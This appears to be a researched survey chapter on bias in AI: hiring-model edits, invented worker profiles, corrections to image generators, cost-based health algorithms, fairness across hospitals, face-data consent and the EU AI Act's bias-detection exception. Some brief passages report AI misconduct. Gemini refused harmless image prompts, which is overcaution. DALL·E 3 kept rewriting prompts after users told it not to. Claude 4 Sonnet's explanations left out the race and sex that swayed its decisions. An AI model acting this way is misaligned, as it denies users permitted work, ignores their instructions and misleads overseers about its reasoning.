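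This experiment shows that realistic details can produce a gap that a simpler test misses. It does not show that the anti-bias instruction caused the gap, because every prompt compared included one. The models' earlier training might have caused it, or the instruction might have interacted with the added details. Karvonen and Marks ruled out the phrases about diversity in Meta's description as the explanation, because the gaps remained about the same size when they removed those phrases.

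The models' explanations did not help identify the cause. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet was 10 to 11 points more likely to recommend Black and female candidates. The researchers examined its explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and none mentioned either one.

They had more success editing the four open models directly. For race and gender, they calculated the midpoint between the two groups along the relevant direction, then moved the model's internal coordinates to that midpoint. If u is a direction with a length of 1 and b is the midpoint, the edit for that direction is

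h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit corrected race and gender bias together, but the researchers did not measure its effect on other biases, such as those about age or disability, so it could have made those worse.

### Reversed gaps in invented workers

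van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, examined finished models without changing them. They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, then compared the profiles with government labour statistics. They generated 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000.

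In 20 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the model invented mostly women for an occupation in which most real workers are men. In another seven, it did the opposite. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but 59% to 100% of the invented chefs, depending on the model. Gemini had the most of these 27 reversals. Women made up 78% of the engineers it invented, compared with 15% of real ones, and 85% of its software developers, compared with 20%.

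The researchers suggest that some companies overcorrected when they tried to reduce bias. This is plausible for Gemini, which was reportedly trained to produce more diverse outputs. But the researchers had no versions of the models from before any such training, so they cannot establish whether it created these gaps.

Some of the reversals may have a simpler explanation. The models tended to give every worker in an occupation the same sex, and in DeepSeek and Mistral the typical occupation was all men or all women. Even a slight preference for one sex then determines the sex of every worker. Women make up 46% of real doctors, for instance, so a small shift could turn a group that should be nearly balanced into one made up mostly of women. This explanation is much less convincing for engineers.

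The racial gaps are also hard to explain as a simple push for diversity. On average, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Adding variety on average evidently does not remove every stereotype, since 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic even though its workers overall had about as much racial variety as real ones.

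### When the right answer depends on the group

The interventions discussed so far aim to make a model treat groups alike, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. A man may need screening for prostate cancer when a woman does not, and the Catholic Church ordains only men as priests. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish between groups when a question calls for it. They warn that methods for reducing bias can make a model worse at this.

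Suppose developers test a model on 100 questions where a person's group should affect the answer and 100 where it should not. The model answers 80 of the first set and 70 of the second correctly. After training that encourages it to ignore groups, it answers 40 of the first set and 95 of the second correctly. A benchmark containing only the second kind of question would show a 25-point improvement, even though the total number of correct answers fell from 150 to 135.

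StereoSet could miss this kind of damage because it counts every preference for a stereotype over its opposite as bias. General knowledge tests could also miss it because only a small share of their questions depend on a person's group. Karvonen and Marks did not intend their edit to erase what models know about race and gender, but its small effect on general knowledge scores does not show that this knowledge survived. An employer could limit the risk by applying such an edit only when the model is used for hiring decisions.

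The right output can also depend on how it will be used. In the American labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used, male software developers earned about $14,000 a year more than female ones. Three of the four models generated profiles in which male and female developers had identical salaries. Equal salaries would be a good basis for a job offer, but they would mislead someone using the profiles to study pay inequality.

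### Do these results apply to current systems?

A model can give equal results for each sex and each race but still give unequal results for Black women. This gerrymandering problem follows from arithmetic, so it applies to models of any size or capability.

The spillover rates are much less likely to carry over to today's leading systems. In Chand and colleagues' experiments, smaller models lost more of their language ability than larger ones, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters. Larger models may have more room to store gender and religion separately, although they still learn from text that links the two. Companies also usually correct their main models through further training, while these experiments edited finished models or changed the prompt. The 31.5% figure therefore shows that spillover can be common, but it is a poor estimate of the rate in leading systems.

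StereoSet also measures how probable a model rates different sentences, which may be a poor guide to the decisions it makes. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence about decisions because they used real résumés and commercial models. But those models are now several generations old, and most of the prompts did not include a detailed job description. Their results also changed with the wording of the prompt, so even a current model's result on one hiring test may not hold for another employer.

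An employer can test its own system more directly by running the same résumés through the software before and after a correction, changing the candidate's apparent race, sex and age separately and in combination. This test does not need access to the model's internal workings, and it would reveal both spillover and a reversed gap.

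## Why did attempts to diversify generated images produce new errors?

A picture of a doctor has to show someone of a particular sex, age and skin colour, even if the prompt mentions none of them. Image generators tend to show the same kind of person every time. Companies have tried to correct this, sometimes with absurd results. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Vikings and Nazi German soldiers, as well as female popes, according to *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025).

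Anyone trying to diversify a generator's images has to decide which prompts to change and what mix of people to aim for. Gemini failed because it applied a reasonable mix to prompts that called for a specific kind of person. Other corrections have overshot their target mix, or changed who appears in the images while leaving in place stereotypes about what those people do.

### How a generator fills in missing details

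Developers train a text-to-image model on captioned pictures, often hundreds of millions from the internet. In the most common design, the diffusion model, they add random noise to each picture and train a network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over 20 to 50 steps, guided by the user's prompt instead of a caption.

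The prompt "a doctor" fits pictures of many different people. If most of the training pictures with similar captions show white men, the model is most likely to generate a white man. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, may have already learned to link "doctor" with men during its own training.

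Most generators also use guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the network makes one prediction, v, with the prompt and one without it. The generator then exaggerates the difference by a factor λ:

guided prediction = v(no prompt) + λ × [v(prompt) − v(no prompt)]

When λ is 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used a value of 7.5 to test Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. High values make pictures fit the prompt more closely but also favour whatever is most typical of it.

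Early audits found the stereotypes one would expect from skewed training data. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced stereotyped images of people for many jobs and traits. The prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin. The same year, Luccioni and colleagues examined images of 150 occupations and found that white people and men dominated them. Naik and Nushi compared images of 43 occupations with American workforce figures and found that the images came within 5% of those figures for only eight occupations.

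### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

Seshadri and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion drew women in about 10% of its pictures of engineers, although women made up 25% of the engineers in its training pictures. They argue that much of this apparent exaggeration of the imbalance arises because the training captions often mention a person's sex, while the researchers' prompts did not.

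Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures of engineers, and 250 of them show women. Of those 250, 150 are captioned "female engineer", and every other picture in the set is captioned only "engineer". Women then appear in 100 of the 850 pictures with the plain caption, or about 12%. A model that faithfully reproduced the pictures captioned "engineer" would draw women about 12% of the time, even though women appear in 25% of the full set.

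Guidance could produce a similar figure by actually exaggerating the skew in the training pictures. Suppose half of the people in those pictures are women, but only a quarter of the engineers are. The word "engineer" then changes the odds of drawing a woman from 1:1 to 1:3. In an idealised calculation, guidance with λ = 2 applies that change twice, which makes the odds 1:9 and the share of women 10%. Real generators follow this rule only roughly, but the calculation shows that the 10% figure cannot settle the dispute. A fairer test would compare the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

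Comparisons with the real workforce have a similar problem, because the result depends on the country. Earlier studies found that models exaggerated the imbalances in American employment figures. *BAFIS* (2026) compared several models with German figures and found no such exaggeration. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models showed a smaller share of men than there is in the German workforce.

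### How a safety filter removed women from DALL·E 2

OpenAI found a different cause of imbalance in 2022, when it removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL·E 2's training data. To measure the filter's effect, it trained two copies of an earlier kind of model, one on the original pictures and one on the filtered ones. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the original pictures generated more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered pictures generated almost only men.

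OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that after filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and "man" 6% less often. It offers two explanations for the difference. The original pictures may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the filter itself may have been biased.

If the captions had originally mentioned women and men equally, these cuts would have lowered women's share of mentions only from 50% to about 48%. That drop seems too small to explain what happened to the chief executives. The filter may have removed a larger share of women from some kinds of picture than from others, which would not show up in a count across all captions.

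OpenAI repaired the damage by reweighting. It trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the original or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining picture the weight

P(original | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture that the classifier rated 80% likely to come from the original collection got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The classifier had to be fairly weak, because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of recognising the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made scarce. After reweighting, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency.

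The repair was meant to match the original data, not to make half of the chief executives women, so it restored the bias that existed before the filter.

The problem began when OpenAI set the filter's threshold to catch nearly every violent or sexual picture, accepting many false positives. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules. For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this increased the amount of training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women.

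### Changing the prompt instead of the data

Later in 2022 OpenAI made DALL·E 2 show a wider range of people when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* states that the aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population. After the change, users in an internal test were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

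The announcement gives no starting figure, so the twelvefold increase could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also omits how the change worked, whether the pictures matched the world's population, and how often diversity appeared where it made no sense.

OpenAI disclosed more about DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expands a user's request for a picture into a longer prompt, which it sends to the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people when a request was vague.

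OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. Describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, but the word "African" did not have the same effect. Passing each prompt through a second language model raised the score on OpenAI's own test from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version without the second model, partly because it was faster.

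Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, tested the result with 50 pictures for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them professions. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30. Women made up 78% of the chief executives it drew, 82% of the surgeons and 73% of the pilots, although only about 6% of real pilots are women. The system also returned its rewritten prompts, one of which had turned "A Doctor" into a detailed description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. It kept rewriting prompts after the researchers told it not to.

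Hammad and Sowah suggest that OpenAI overcorrected. The rewriting affected the pictures, but it may not have caused the surplus of women, because according to OpenAI the model already generated too many women without it.

### What went wrong with Gemini?

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini that generates pictures of people, then paused it about three weeks later. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may, for example, want pictures of football players to include more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

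Over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, and that someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have got one.

Many outsiders inferred that Gemini was adding words about race and sex to users' prompts before passing them to Imagen 2, the model that generated the images. This is plausible, because OpenAI had described doing the same with DALL·E 3 four months earlier. But Google confirmed only that it had tuned the feature, which could also mean that it had trained the model further.

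OpenAI's published rule for DALL·E 2 applied to any prompt that described a person without specifying race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" specifies neither, so a system that followed the rule literally would diversify the soldiers. The system can avoid this error only if it can use some knowledge of history, an ability that Wang and colleagues call difference awareness.

Google began restoring pictures of people in August 2024, starting with paying users and a newer model, Imagen 3. Friedrich and colleagues later found that Imagen 3 rarely gave people traits that contradicted the prompt. It still had the older problem of showing too narrow a range of people when the prompt left the choice open. They had no results from the paused version, so they couldn't tell how much Google had changed.

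The episode also influenced American policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It doesn't name Google, but it cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about history, and ideologically neutral. Historical accuracy is a clear standard for a picture of the Founding Fathers, but neutrality is much harder to apply to a prompt like "a nurse", because any mix of people in the images reflects a choice.

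### Testing for too little and too much diversity

A test that only rewards variety would have given the paused version of Gemini a high score. Friedrich and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 60 prompts, of which 20 leave a person's traits open, 20 imply a gender and 20 imply a race. They measured two quantities:

- Precision is the share of the groups in the pictures that belong there. If a model draws both men and women as popes, its precision for gender is 50%.
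- Recall is the share of the groups that belong there that actually appear. If a model draws only men as chief executives, its recall is 50%.

Most of the nine models tested had high precision but low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but was also the most likely to add people who didn't belong.

The researchers then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering the pictures towards random groups regardless of the prompt caused the same kind of error as Firefly. The best method used a language model to identify which traits a prompt left open, then rewrote the prompt to vary only those. It had higher precision and recall than the uncorrected model, so increasing variety did not have to increase errors. But the benchmark is small, and another AI model classified the race and gender of the people in the pictures.

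Historical events are a harder test because the model needs information about who took part. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark with 756 entries, such as the participants in a particular battle or treaty. A language model used Wikipedia to record which groups were present, and two people who checked a sample found about 93% of the labels correct.

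The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group of participants. They then repeated the request, adding either a call for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" or a reminder that anyone can hold the role. They scored each picture by the share of possible groups it correctly included or left out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it is correct for five of the seven racial categories, or 71%.

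| Request to DALL·E 3 | Racial groups correct | Sexes correct |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Call for diverse groups | 56.6% | 71.7% |
| Call for diverse groups, plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 77.5% |
| Reminder that anyone can hold the role | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Reminder, plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 79.3% |

Wan and colleagues report that the additions reduced accuracy by 11.03% on average. This seems to be a relative figure, since the scores in the table fell by 7 to 9 percentage points. Stable Diffusion's scores fell by at most about 5 points.

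DALL·E 3 was far from accurate even without the additions to its prompts. OpenAI's automatic rewriting may be partly responsible, because it probably altered the supposedly unmodified prompts too. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 doesn't rewrite prompts and was about as inaccurate on race.

To correct the errors, the researchers had a language model look up the event on Wikipedia and add what it found to the prompt. Accuracy returned to roughly the original level for sex and rose above it for race. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers used the same Wikipedia search to create the benchmark's answers. The search also adds a delay, and the method can't help when nobody recorded who was present.

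### Why some corrections overshoot

Even when a prompt really does leave the choice open, a correction can miss its target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, tested four corrections on 30 occupations, using an older version of Stable Diffusion. They sorted the people in the pictures by skin tone into light, medium and dark, and aimed for a third of each. If pᵢ is the actual share of a skin tone and qᵢ the target share, the error is

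Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

An exact match scores 0, and a set of pictures with only one skin tone scores 0.67.

| Method | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average, including middle-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Fixed number of pictures per group | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

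Without correction, the model generated mostly light-skinned people in high-status jobs, while nearly half of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. EntiGen, which changes the prompt, and ITI-GEN, which learns from reference pictures, both produced results further from equal shares than the uncorrected model did. With EntiGen, 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs had dark skin. Fair Diffusion, which steers the picture as it forms, reduced the imbalance in high-status jobs but worsened it in low-status ones, where the model already favoured dark skin.

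Nizam and Davis trace the overshoot to the captions. When people caption a picture of a doctor, they rarely mention light skin but more often mention dark skin. The model therefore responds strongly to a request for dark skin and hardly at all to one for light skin. These captions leave ordinary prompts with a narrow range of results, and they can also make an explicit correction too strong.

The researchers' own method uses a separate prompt for each group and generates a fixed number of pictures from each. It came closest to the target on average, though they had also chosen the target. They did not check whether naming a group changed other parts of the picture, such as clothes or surroundings.

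Developers can also fine-tune the model toward a target share for each group. In a method from Shen and colleagues (2023), the model generates a batch of images, a classifier estimates how many people belong to each group, and training adjusts the model to bring those shares closer to the target. This avoids rewriting users' prompts, but the classifier's mistakes distort the result. If it labels 10% of women as men and never labels men as women, a model that appears to draw equal numbers is really drawing 56% women. Friedrich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also diversify images when the prompt calls for a specific group.

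### Which people should the pictures show?

The right mix of people in generated images is partly a moral question, and researchers seldom defend their answer. Smith and colleagues reviewed work from 2022 to 2025 and found that most studies either aimed for equal shares of each group or compared images with real-world statistics, without explaining why their choice was fair. Few stated how close to the target a model had to come to pass.

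The choice can make a large difference. The table uses Gupta and Brown's figures for the American workforce and four versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Share of women | Equal shares | US workforce | Stable Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 16% | 3–4% |
| Scientists | 50% | 48% | 1–18% |
| Hair stylists | 50% | 92% | 30–48% |

The equal-shares and workforce targets require nearly the same correction for scientists, but for engineers, equal shares would require three times as many women as the workforce target. The figures for hair stylists look odd, since a stereotyped model should draw mostly women. The software that classified the pictures may have mistaken some women for men. Its labels matched a human reviewer's for 48 of 50 pictures, but the sample was small.

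Equal shares give every group the same visibility and suit prompts for which matching real statistics would be harmful. Nizam and Davis used them for "a person suspected of a crime", because arrest records partly reflect where police patrol. The weakness is that each group's share depends on how many racial categories are used. Each group would get 25% of the pictures with the four categories Friedrich and colleagues use, but about 14% with DoFaiR's seven.

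Matching the real workforce is a better target for someone illustrating an article about who does a job today, but it preserves existing inequality. It also requires a precise job title. About 29% of American janitors are women, compared with 89% of maids and housekeepers, and "a cleaner" could mean either. Even a model that matched the workforce perfectly would often show a user no variety. If 16% of the engineers it drew were women, about half of all sets of four pictures of engineers would contain only men.

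OpenAI admits that the mix of people in its images may not match any actual culture or region. Tailoring pictures to the user's location could make them more familiar, but location is a poor guide to what a user wants to see. Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask Meta's image generator for a politician, and 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. When they used a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. A Pakistani student preparing a talk on Brazil would have to notice and correct this.

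**Historical fact** should override the other targets when a prompt refers to a real event or person. It offers no guidance for "a doctor".

Users could also set the mix themselves, as Nizam and Davis propose. This makes the choice visible, but someone could use it to exclude a group. I think the best default depends on the purpose of the picture, which is rarely clear from a short prompt. Most people would find it tiresome to state the purpose every time, but a generator could display a question about it when the answer would matter.

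### What do recent audits find?

In early 2026, the defaults of commercial generators were still extreme and differed between companies. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 1,600 pictures with each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that didn't describe the person.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
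|---|---|---|
| A human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| An individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| A person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, Gemini drew 93.7% women and GPT Image drew 70.6% men. Software classified about 96% of the people from each model as white. The software may have overstated the white share for Gemini, whose pictures included many people with medium skin tones.

Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected an earlier bias towards men. That might explain the women in the images, but a general push for diversity should also have produced more than a handful of people who weren't white. The audit can't identify the cause, but it does show that a single prompt reveals little, since replacing "a human being" with "someone" changed GPT Image's output from almost all men to mostly women.

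Newer models are not reliably more balanced. In Gupta and Brown's test of 20 occupations, men made up 77% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81% by the later SDXL and 70% by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version tested. Over the same versions, the share of people who appeared white rose from 57% to 62%. SDXL's result may be misleading because the researchers generated smaller pictures than it was designed to make.

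*EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven more recent models on emergency scenes. Most of the people shown in danger were men, as were most of the nearest bystanders. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall bias score, at 17.55, and Qwen-Image-2512 had the highest, at 37.12. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three models using prompts that mentioned places, occupations or surnames. But here another Google model, Imagen 4 Fast, over-represented white people the most, and the skin tones in its images were lighter and less varied.

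### Men at work, women posing

All of these audits count who appears in the pictures, so they can't detect stereotypes about what those people are doing. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prompted four openly available models for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, starting each pair from the same random noise. The models nearly always drew the requested sex, but the men were more often doing the job, while the women were more often idle or posing for the camera.

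These differences in activity appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. In three of the four models, they were larger for jobs that few women hold. The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model. The average age gap ranged from 2 to 9 years, depending on the model.

A generator settles most of a picture's layout in the first 10% to 20% of its steps. Chakraborty and colleagues used this to correct the poses without changing the person's sex. For the early steps, their method averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman in the job:

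v = ½ v(man) + ½ v(woman)

It then follows the user's actual prompt. This removed 58% to 72% of the difference that the occupation had added and took about 20% more computing. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested sex.

Other methods were less successful. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion reversed some of the differences, so that the men were the ones posing, and left the total difference 29% larger than before. Its average score looked excellent because the reversed differences cancelled out the remaining ones. The researchers' own method had much less effect on clothes, expressions and age, which form later in the process, and it reduced the age gap by only 29% to 40%.

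## What can changes to the data or the model not remedy?

Developers can close every gap they measure and still have a system that harms one group. The training labels may measure the wrong thing, or the system may be used in a setting where its corrections no longer work. A correction may need data that is unlawful or wrong to collect. Some uses do harm even when the system is equally accurate for every group.

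### The health software that predicted cost instead of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The product used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

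At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, they also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia.

The product predicted cost nearly as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked calibration against the recorded costs would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

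If each chronic illness led to $2,000 of spending a year on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, a perfect prediction of cost would be $8,000 for both a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. More records of the same kind would bring a model closer to that prediction, so they would preserve the bias. Adding records only from Black patients would not help either, because they would show the same low spending.

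Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
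| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for help. The model got better at identifying sick patients but worse at identifying expensive ones. With a fixed number of places, some white patients would lose theirs, but those selected would be sicker overall and so have a stronger claim to the help.

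The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias, and their result is good evidence that biased records don't make a fair system impossible. But to fix it, they had to ask what the programme was for, a question that no analysis of the cost records could have settled. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies might reasonably choose avoidable cost as its label. The label the researchers chose may also retain some of the bias, since patients who rarely see a doctor can have undiagnosed illnesses.

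*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. Newer tools make it easier to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes one that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased of the three labels. But someone still has to think of a better label and have records of it, and some records don't exist, such as a complete record of who commits crimes.

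### Does fairness survive a move to another hospital?

A correction that suits one population can harm another. In the earlier blood-test example, separate thresholds of 1 and 2 equalised the error rates because group B's scores ran one point higher than group A's. Suppose the difference came from local diet, and the hospital sells its system to a city where both groups eat the same food and have the same scores. With group B's threshold still at 2, the system would miss half of that group's ill patients. The single uncorrected threshold of 1.08 would have treated both groups the same.

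In general, if an error rate changes by some amount in each group when a system moves, then

new gap = old gap + (change in group A − change in group B)

A developer who has made the old gap zero has no control over the part in brackets.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to report that nothing was wrong. They used six training methods, including ordinary training, resampling and worst-group training, then tested the models on five other image collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They mainly measured fairness by the gap between groups in the share of ill patients whom a model wrongly cleared.

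In Boston, the miss rate for an enlarged heart under ordinary training differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods closed such gaps with little loss of overall performance. But when the task was to report that nothing was wrong, models with more equal error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as expected from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

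Models that performed well overall in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and trait studied, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when fairness was measured by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung when it was measured by race and sex.

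A gap between groups can appear when a model is used in a new place. One model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate in California. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

There is less evidence on race than the number of collections suggests, because only the Boston and Californian ones recorded it. The results on race therefore show what happens between two American hospital systems, not between countries.

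Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model before knowing where it will be used. They found that the smallest fairness gap in Boston was a poor guide to fairness elsewhere. Models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex were fairer elsewhere, on average across 42 comparisons. One likely reason is that a model relying on demographic shortcuts fails when the link between a disease and a group changes. Their very small p-values for this finding probably overstate its certainty, since they seem to come from repeatedly resampling the same 42 comparisons. Removing demographic information would also be a mistake where it matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer.

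Another approach is to make the training data more varied. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added synthetic images of under-represented groups and conditions, for which real images are often too rare to collect. This can prepare a model for patients who seldom appear in its training data, but synthetic images cannot account in advance for how a particular hospital will select, scan and diagnose its patients.

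The most reliable remedy is for each hospital to test a system on its own patients and keep testing it. Yang and colleagues recommend this and note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests at outside hospitals. But a small hospital may not have enough patients from every group to measure a gap between them, and the groups with too few are the most likely to need the test.

### Whose faces fill the gap?

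Collecting more data from a scarce group puts a greater burden on its members. If a group makes up 5% of the population and a company wants as many face images from it as from everyone else combined, each member is 19 times as likely to end up in the dataset as someone outside the group. The people the old system served worst therefore bear a disproportionate share of the loss of privacy.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs with detailed measurements of each face, to help researchers make face recognition fairer and more accurate. The pictures came from Flickr, where photographers had posted them under licences that allowed reuse. NBC News reported that March that many photographers and the people in their pictures did not know about the project. A photographer's licence deals with copyright and does not amount to consent from the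 person photographed. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but people had no easy way to find out whether it had theirs. Residents of Illinois, where companies need permission to collect face measurements, later sued.

Later that year, the New York Daily News reported on a contractor collecting face scans for Google, which wanted its phones to recognise people with dark skin more reliably. Workers said that their managers had told them to approach homeless people in Atlanta, and that some people received a $5 gift card without learning that the phone was recording their face. Google suspended the collection and began investigating.

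The fair aim of both projects does not excuse deceiving the people who supplied the data, even though Google's would have helped dark-skinned customers unlock their phones. Companies can get proper consent, but Sony spent roughly $74 a photograph on its consent-based benchmark. At that rate, a training set of a million photographs would cost about $74 million.

### When may a European company use sensitive data to look for bias?

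European data protection law generally forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. A company therefore needs an exception to check whether its software makes more mistakes about one ethnic group. The AI Act originally had one in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

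The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph in July 2026 with a broader Article 4a, which is now in force. The new article also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias.

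According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, a company may use the data only when this is "strictly necessary" and meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
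- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed replacing the strict necessity test with an ordinary necessity test. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, the National Law Review reported. Legislators kept it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

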